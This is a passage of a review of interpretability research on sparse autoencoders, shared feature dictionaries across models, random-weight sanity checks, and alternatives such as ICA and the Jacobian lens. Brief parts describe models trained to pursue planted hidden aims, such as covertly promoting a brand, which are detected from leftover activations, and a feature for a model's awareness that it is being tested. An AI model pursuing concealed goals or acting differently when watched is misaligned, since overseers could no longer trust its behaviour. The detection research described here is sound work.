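The most important group is different in each model. The heads that contribute most to Pythia's performance make OLMoE less accurate. Across the four tasks, no two of the twelve task-model combinations had the same main cause with a similar effect.

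Xu's study is a single-author preprint. It includes only one training run of each model, so the differences could be due to chance in training. The control, which switches off random heads in the same layers, was also noisy. For the repeated-name heads in OLMo, it caused an average drop of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the correct name only 57% of the time, which is surprising because Wang and colleagues first described the circuit for this task in that model. Another group should repeat the experiment.

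Circuits can also vary within a model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another variant. On the two-name task, this happened in all three models tested. Xu gave every model the same prompts, so wording doesn't explain the differences in the table, but a different wording might have produced different results.

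These results conflict less than they seem to because they describe circuits at different levels of detail. "The model finds the state, then its capital" can be true of two models that use quite different heads and features. Broad explanations of this kind probably carry over better than lists of components. Researchers who identify particular features in Gemma should therefore limit their claims to Gemma until someone has checked another model.

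A proper test of whether circuits carry over to other models would use several wordings of each task and several training runs of each model. If two models share circuits, the circuits found in them should differ no more than those found in two runs of the same model.

### Reading a new model through a reference atlas

To reuse a dictionary on a different model, a researcher needs a way to translate between the two models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose training one dictionary on several models together and labelling it once. Their encoder takes the activations of four reference models together and produces one list of feature strengths, $z$. Each reference model has its own decoder, which turns $z$ back into that model's activations. To add a new model, they fit only a new decoder $D$, so that $Dz$ is as close as possible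 to the new model's activations.

They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, and then added the missing model to each. The table compares how well an atlas describes each model when it is one of the four references and when it is added later. The last two columns show how much the model's next-token predictions worsen when the atlas's reconstruction replaces its activations.

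| | Variation unexplained, reference | Variation unexplained, added later | Increase in prediction loss, reference | Increase in prediction loss, added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 35% | 59% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 53% | 73% | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Mistral's predictions are preserved fairly well, but Qwen's are not. Wu and Che conclude that much of what Qwen represents is absent from the other four models. They reject the explanation that Qwen is simply hard to fit, because the atlas that included Qwen described it well. But the unexplained variation rose slightly more for Mistral than for Qwen, so either the part of Qwen's activations that the atlas misses matters more to Qwen's predictions, or the measure of variation is a poor guide.

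The method may also be too restrictive. The new model has a decoder but no encoder, so its own activations don't affect which features are active. Ognev and colleagues tried this approach with their own dictionary and a Gemma model that the dictionary had not included. Without an encoder, the dictionary explained 80% as much variation as a separate SAE did, and this rose to 98% when they trained an encoder too. Some of the gap that Wu and Che attribute to Qwen could come from the missing encoder.

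Because the encoder is missing, atlas users also have to run all four reference models to find out which features are active on a prompt. Together, the models take up more than 60 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter.

Wu and Che make good use of the part of the activations that the atlas fails to reconstruct. They trained the two added models to pursue hidden aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and then trained a small SAE on this leftover part. A feature for the hidden aim ranked first in all six runs. With an ordinary SAE, the best such feature in Mistral ranked twelfth. Wu and Che planted these aims themselves, so the method is still unproven on aims that arise naturally.

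### SharedSAE: one dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues wanted a dictionary shared across several models that works when only one of them is running. Theirs has 32,768 features and covers one layer, about 85% of the way through the model, in each of four base models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

The four models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to find activations that correspond to the same text in each model. One model may use a single token for "1989" while another uses "198" and "9". The researchers' program goes through all four token sequences together and extends whichever piece of text is shortest until all four pieces match. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of the piece.

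Every model has its own encoder and decoder. Feature 8319 therefore has a different direction in each model, and what the models share is its number and its label. If $a_m$ is the list of feature strengths from model $m$'s encoder, training selects the 128 features with the highest totals in

$$\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}.$$

The division prevents one model from dominating the others. Suppose Gemma gives two features strengths of 900 and 1,200, and Llama gives them 1.2 and 0.5. Simple addition would favour the second feature because Gemma's numbers are so much larger. After division, the totals are $0.60 + 0.92 = 1.52$ and $0.80 + 0.38 = 1.18$, so the first feature ranks higher. Without this step, Gemma had 93% of the weight.

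Half of the training steps use only one randomly chosen model to select the features, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Training also rewards each decoder for reconstructing its model's activations from the other models' feature strengths, after adjusting for scale.

#### How it compares with separate dictionaries

Ognev and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE of the same size for each model on the same text. They then compared these with SharedSAE when each model selected its features alone:

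| Model | Variation explained, separate SAE | Variation explained, SharedSAE | Change in predictions (KL), separate SAE | Change in predictions (KL), SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.8% | 80.4% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.7% | 79.4% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 81.2% | 79.5% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 86.8% | 82.1% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Mean | 83.1% | 80.3% | 0.27 | 0.33 |

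On average, SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variation as the separate SAEs. Its effect on predictions varies more between models, and it disturbs Qwen3's predictions about two-thirds more than the separate SAE does. The separate SAEs were also fairly easy to match, because all the dictionaries trained on about 4 million positions, repeated many times, whereas Gemma Scope's SAEs trained on at least 4 billion tokens. Separate SAEs trained on that much text might outperform SharedSAE by more.

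The same feature also behaves similarly in different models. Its activations in two models have a median correlation of 0.79, about the same as for the best matches between the two Qwen3 dictionaries trained with different seeds. But training rewards this agreement. In a smaller test, Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for reconstructing one model's activations from another's. The variation explained in these cross-model reconstructions fell from 60% to 4%, while each model's reconstruction from its own activations hardly changed. So the four models can share a dictionary, but other dictionaries can be about as accurate for each model without the features matching across models. SharedSAE is better evidence that researchers can build a common dictionary than that models naturally have the same features.

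The labels are a fairer test, because training didn't use them. The researchers sampled 100 features and had a language model write a label describing each one. Only about 17% got a shared label that was clear (scoring at least 0.9 out of 1) in at least one model. Those labels averaged 0.85 across all four models, so good labels do carry over. Most features had no good label, but the separate SAEs did no better.

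Labels carried over between models better than the effects of interventions did. Features with clear labels in one model tended to have clear labels in the others, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.37 for whether changing the feature produced the described behaviour. A researcher can therefore borrow a label from another model but should repeat the intervention in their own model.

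#### Adding models later

After finishing the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues froze it and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. When they left out one of the four original models and added it afterwards, the frozen dictionary explained 97% to 98% as much as a separate SAE. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Tencent's Hunyuan 1.8B, it did slightly better than separate SAEs.

Qwen3.5 2B was a harder case because three-quarters of its layers replace ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation. It reached 97% after practice on feature selection alone, and 43% without that practice.

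The main benefit of SharedSAE is that researchers can compare models feature by feature. It doesn't save much of the cost of preparing a dictionary, since it has 478 million parameters, as many as four separate SAEs of the same size. It does reduce labelling, but the saving is larger for human work on the labels than for automatic descriptions, which Paulo and colleagues estimate cost only about $7 for 32,768 features.

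A convincing test of reuse would start with one labelled dictionary and attach models of 8 to 70 billion parameters from families it has never included. Another group would then check whether the existing labels predict activations on new text and whether interventions have the same effects as in the original models. Training separate SAEs for comparison would take billions of tokens.

### Larger models, mixture-of-experts models and reasoning training

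In the Dallas experiment, Hanna and colleagues had to use a question that Gemma 2 2B could answer. Researchers can't trace a behaviour in a small model if it appears only in larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen3 family and concluded that latent planning, in which a model settles on a later word before writing the words that lead up to it, emerges as models get larger. Someone who studied only the smallest Qwen3 model could easily conclude that language models don't plan.

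A larger model may also use different components for the same task. Xu cites a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which is much larger than the models in most circuit research. The study found that Chinchilla used different attention heads than small models do for the same task.

*Towards Universality* (2024) treats size and architecture as separate questions, and there is less evidence on size. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with the 9B model from the same family, which is less than four times as large. Wu and Che's models are all about the same size, and SharedSAE has not been used on models above about 2 billion parameters. None of these experiments includes a model above 9 billion parameters, while NDIF already offers models with 405 billion and 671 billion.

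*Towards Universality* compares a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. It finds their circuits analogous in structure, with some differences. Together with the Qwen3.5 result, this suggests that features and broad mechanisms can carry over between models with quite different designs.

The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is less encouraging. In OLMoE, the heads that attend to the previous token were the main cause of the model's answers on three of Xu's four tasks. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models in general rely on this simple mechanism, and predicts the same result for others, such as Mixtral. But Xu tested only one such model, so the pattern might be peculiar to OLMoE. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model on identical text, several times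 each. An easier first step would be to apply Lan and colleagues' method to the Qwen-Scope dictionaries for Qwen3 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which use the same tokenizer.

None of these experiments compares a model before and after it is trained to reason at length. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient place to begin, because Llama Scope provides feature dictionaries for it and DeepSeek has trained a version of it to imitate R1. Researchers could check whether the dictionaries reconstruct activations as well on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's version as on ordinary text, and whether changing a given feature has the same effect in both models.

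## Whether shared tools entrench a disputed method

A finding that is an artefact of the method is worth little, even if it holds in five model families. Critics of SAEs think at least some findings are artefacts, and they worry that free dictionaries make this harder to notice. Researchers who can load a dictionary with one function call have a reason to use it even when another method would answer the question better. Each resulting paper makes SAEs look more like the standard method, and laboratories respond by publishing more dictionaries.

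DeepMind's account of Gemma Scope 2 fits the last step. McDougall and colleagues say they trained it in response to a surge of research using SAEs, and that they were encouraged by the work their first release made possible. But a useful tool would also attract users and then more investment. Whether this growth is a mistake depends on how well SAEs work, and on whether their users would notice if SAEs worked poorly.

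### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary against the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs of four designs on these activations, giving each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

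When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200, although they still explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. Every design explained about 71% of the variation, so good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has found the right features.

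Both Gemma Scopes use JumpReLU, while Llama Scope used a form of TopK. Llama Scope is still at risk, because TopK seems to depend on keeping the right number of features, and nobody knows that number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features it kept rose from 20 to 50.

The artificial problem may be harder than the real one in one respect. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so when $k$ features are active, the others add an error of roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ to the reading of any one of them. That is $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ in the artificial data, but only $\sqrt{76/2304} \approx 0.18$ for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 76 active features. But real features tend to occur together, unlike the artificial ones, and Korznikov and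 colleagues expect this to make recovery harder.

The second experiment compared fully trained SAEs with 73,728 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs in which an essential part stayed at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions stay fixed and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen version lets each feature direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

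| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept from one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

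The rows use somewhat different sparsity levels. The label score measures how well a language model can tell from a feature's description which passages activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.50 on both the label score and concept detection. A successful edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this depends heavily on the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. If a direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$, it equals

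$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $r$ and training can choose it freely. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, $u$ can point almost anywhere, so each feature has plenty of room to learn. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder are stricter tests, and they explain much less of the variation and are worse at editing facts.

The exception is concept detection, where a dictionary with random directions did as well as a trained one, probably because some of the random dictionary's tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. Someone who searches a released dictionary for a "sentiment" feature could therefore find, by chance, one that predicts sentiment fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

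### Readable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with several versions that had learned little or nothing:

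- a model whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained vectors for the input tokens left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step.

A control experiment used the trained model but gave it a new random vector for each token, so the word "bank" looked different every time it occurred.

The researchers trained SAEs on 100 million tokens from each version, sampled 100 features per SAE, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. The same model was then given passages with certain words marked and had to judge from the description alone whether the feature was active on those words. For the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one. An earlier Anthropic study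 also found that description scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers. The test therefore seems to work on very small models but fail on the larger ones that researchers most want to understand.

An untrained model can still have readable features because text is already sparse, in that any particular word is absent from most sentences. A random network scrambles the vector for each token but mostly preserves which token it was, and an SAE may be able to undo the scrambling. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks add sparse structure of their own, but leave the question open.

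They did find a measure that tells the models apart. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the total activation (the base of the logarithm only sets the unit). A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight cities has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, because most features responded to one or a few tokens.

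Trained models contain something that random ones lack, but the usual label score doesn't measure it. To guard against being misled by the score, a user of a released dictionary can fairly easily check whether a feature's top passages all contain the same word.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Someone choosing a method needs to know whether a simpler one would work as well. Wu and colleagues made such a comparison in AxBench and found SAEs uncompetitive for steering and detecting concepts. DeepMind reported its own negative results in March 2025, eight months after it released the first Gemma Scope. Korznikov and colleagues cite both as evidence that SAEs underperform in practical applications.

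How useful SAE features appear can depend on the strength of the simpler method they are compared with. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast two 2025 studies of classifiers that used either SAE features or the model's ordinary activations. Gallifant and colleagues got good results for SAE features on Gemma, compared with a classifier that read only the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues added a classifier that could draw on the activations at all the tokens, and the apparent advantage of pooled SAE features shrank. If the complaint in a ten-sentence review comes in the second sentence, the last activation may contain little trace of it. A method that combines all the tokens will then look better, whether or not it uses an SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not explain the whole disagreement, since both studies tried combining tokens.

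Small choices elsewhere, such as prompt wording, can matter just as much. In a study of how Gemma 2 2B classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the gain from an SAE-based method was 37 points with one prompt wording and 3 with another. Testing only the first wording would have made SAEs look very valuable.

### What the critics had to train

Released dictionaries only partly reduced the work of the experiments above, although tools that make SAE research easier should make criticism of SAEs easier too. Korznikov and colleagues trained all their own SAEs, even though Gemma Scope covers the same layer of the same model, because a fair comparison requires the trained and frozen versions to share their starting weights, data and settings. Each run took about 12 hours on one A100. With three designs, four versions of each and five sparsity levels, they needed 60 runs, or about 30 days on a single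 chip, not counting the checks on other layers and on Llama 3 8B. Heap and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, since nobody publishes dictionaries for models with random weights.

The two groups relied more on open software and model checkpoints than on open dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues used an open-source training library and the SAEBench tests. Heap and colleagues used a public labelling pipeline and the Pythia checkpoints that EleutherAI had saved before training began.

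Released dictionaries help more when the critic wants to compare SAEs with another method. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared an older statistical technique with public SAEs at every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5 2B. The first two models alone have 38 layers, so without the releases Liu and Han, one of whom works independently and the other at a university, would have had to train at least 38 dictionaries just for the comparison. The releases also let them compare their technique with dictionaries that Google and Alibaba had tuned, so nobody can object that they trained weak SAEs to make their own method look good.

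### Reasons to keep using SAEs

The publishers have improved their dictionaries since the first criticisms. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalised features that are active too often, which are usually harder to interpret, and eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. They also trained a few dictionaries further so that the model's predictions change less when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. This should favour features that affect the model's predictions over those that only help reconstruct its activations.

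McDougall and colleagues judge their dictionaries mainly by reconstruction and automatic labels, two of the measures that Korznikov and Heap showed to be insufficient. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. They also say their views have changed over the past year: they are excited about tracing large circuits and using SAEs to debug strange model behaviour, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". Their list of open problems asks outsiders to find practical tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines, and to test how robust claims about interpretable features are. DeepMind is therefore supplying the dictionaries partly so that others can find out what they are useful for.

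Anthropic's experience is a better test of whether free downloads keep people using SAEs, because the company can train its own dictionaries for Claude and has the resources to try alternatives. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson call SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. They describe how researchers take a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the important active features, such as one for the model's awareness that it is being tested. The researchers can then use that feature to monitor other conversations or to build an attribution graph.

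They also point out that even a short conversation produces thousands of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or word choice. To address both problems, they propose averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and training an SAE on the averages. If 50 features are active at a time, an ordinary SAE gives 15,000 feature activations for a 300-token turn, and a turn-averaged one gives 50.

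In one example, a model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concern arithmetic and digits, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerns incorrect answers to number puzzles. Both SAEs were trained on the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared them. Claude judged that the averaged features described a turn more completely 77% of the time. When the task was to pick the right turn from ten, accuracy was 74% with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, because ordinary features often preserve particular words.

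Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary. The results compare one SAE with another, so the objection that a probe might do as well remains. But they are useful evidence about why researchers work on SAEs, since a laboratory that doesn't need free dictionaries still finds SAEs worth improving.

#### Useful features and true explanations

The Qwen Team intends Qwen-Scope for steering, evaluating and further training its models. Success at any of these would be a good reason to publish dictionaries, especially if the features outperformed a steering vector or probe made from the same examples, but it would not show that the features are the ones the model computes with. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise separate four questions: whether an SAE recovers the right features, whether the labels are accurate, whether an explanation matches what the model does, and whether the features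 are useful for a task. They point out that success on one does not imply success on the others.

They cite a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a toy model with two numbers makes clear. The first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second is always 0, but would change the answer if it ever moved. A researcher tests the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ by copying its value from a true statement, $(1, 0)$, to a false one, $(-1, 0)$. The values along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$:

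$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, and the answer changes. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses $v$ to represent truth, when the edit worked through a route the model never uses on its own. $v$ would still work well for steering.

The harm from openly released dictionaries depends on the claim they are used to support. A company that wants to control its model may be right to use a dictionary that a scientist should distrust. If a paper uses a feature to filter toxic text, researchers can test that filter directly against others. Explaining why the model produced the text requires much stronger evidence, and a convincing feature label makes it tempting to stop looking for it too early.

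### What Neuronpedia added next

Neuronpedia, which hosts free SAE dictionaries, has also added tools for other methods. If free dictionaries locked the field into SAEs, the organisations that host them would probably keep adding SAEs and little else. Lin, in *Neuronpedia*, first presented the site as a game in which the public would explain individual neurons, and later turned it into a research tool for SAEs. Between May and November 2026, Neuronpedia announced natural language autoencoders, a browser for attention heads, the Jacobian lens and an improved version of it, and then neurons again, together with ICA Lens.

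It also kept adding SAEs, including dictionaries for single layers of eight Qwen and OLMo models in May alone. A host's offerings are only indirect evidence of what researchers use. Most of the SAE studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues survey date from 2025 or 2026, so the early criticisms did not stop people from using the method. But researchers who now visit the site for free tools have alternatives, and these differ greatly in how much preparation they need.

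#### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models trained together. One describes an activation in words, so the user gets sentences instead of a list of features. The other tries to recover the activation from the description, which shows how much information the text preserved. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn that an NLA can confabulate, or give a fluent but false explanation, and ask for reliable tests that developers can't easily game.

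Someone still has to train two models before anyone can read an activation with an NLA. The first two NLAs on Neuronpedia, which Anthropic trained for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each covered a single layer. Neuronpedia lets each user request 120 explanations an hour, of up to 16 tokens each. Users therefore depend on a publisher much as they do with SAEs. However, Anthropic released its training code, and by July an outside contributor had trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not use it to reproduce more complex findings, such as a model planning a line of poetry.

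NLAs can also support the older method, SAEs. Lin and Chanin gave the NLA's first model an SAE feature's direction instead of an activation, and the model sometimes wrote a label that matched the passages where the feature was most active. They don't know why this works and call their test very unscientific. If the technique proves reliable, it could make labelling cheaper and help check the usual labels without relying on the same passages.

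#### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed at Anthropic, translates an activation in the middle of a model into words that the model might be about to use. It needs one matrix per layer, which describes how a small change in that layer's activation affects the final activations on average. *jspace-lenses*, an independent replication for two models, gives the definition as

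$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h^\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h^\ell)\big).$$

The average runs over many prompts and over positions $t'$ at or after $t$. $W_U$ is the model's own matrix for turning its final activation into scores for the next token.

Lin and Chanin asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top word in the lens was "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens scores only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it can't directly name a concept that has no word of its own.

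Fitting a lens requires no second model and very little text. According to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, about 100 prompts are enough for a useful first lens, and the released ones were fitted on 1,000. The matrix for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 17 million entries ($4096^2$). An SAE with 131,000 features for the same layer has 64 times as many parameters.

Within a week of the launch, Neuronpedia's demo supported 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and the site offered fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama. DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 3, by contrast, arrived nine months after the model. When a tool takes so little work to prepare for a new model, publishers have much less influence over which models people study.

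#### ICA Lens

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method much older than SAEs for language models. Liu and Han start from the idea that a meaningful direction should be selective, with values near zero on most tokens and large values on a few. Activations along a random direction roughly follow a bell curve, and ICA looks for the directions along which they deviate from it most.

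Excess kurtosis measures this deviation:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{mean of } (z - \bar z)^4}{\big(\text{mean of } (z - \bar z)^2\big)^2} - 3,$$

where $z$ is the value along the direction. A bell curve scores 0. A direction with the value 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest scores 95.

Liu and Han fit ICA with a million activations per layer, whereas each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion. ICA also doesn't need the gradient-based training that SAEs do. Earlier attempts to fit it often failed because a few unusually large activations dominated the calculation. Liu and Han rescale every activation to the same length and accept a result once 95% of the directions have settled. On GPT-2 Small, these changes raised the number of layers with a usable result from 2 to 10 out of 12. For the remaining layers, they look for fewer directions.

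Experts tried to label 150 of the directions, sampled from three models. They could label 142, and were highly confident about 127 of those. A second expert tested these 127 labels with new prompts, some that should activate the direction and some that should not, and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. On SAEBench, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs at detecting concepts. It was better than the SAEs at altering one concept without affecting others when the test allowed changes to only a small or moderate number of directions.

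Heap and colleagues' random-weight test would be worth repeating here. Liu and Han found that the directions with the highest kurtosis tend to depend on the least context, often a single word or short phrase, which makes them easy to label. SAE features from untrained models may get good label scores for the same reason, since they respond to one or a few tokens.

Their measurements also provide some support for SAEs. The directions in the public dictionaries had much higher kurtosis than random directions, although they were not trained for high kurtosis. SAEs therefore find statistically unusual directions, whether or not the labels are accurate.

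ICA is unlikely to replace large dictionaries because, as *Future projects* points out, standard ICA can find at most as many directions as the activation has entries. For Gemma 2 2B that is 2,304 per layer, and *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* lists fits of that size for the early layers. The smallest Gemma Scope SAEs for the model have about 16,000 directions. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a quick first look that can help a researcher decide where training an SAE would be worthwhile. But for their comparison they chose models that already had public SAEs, so even this alternative has so far been tried mostly on models that SAE publishers picked.
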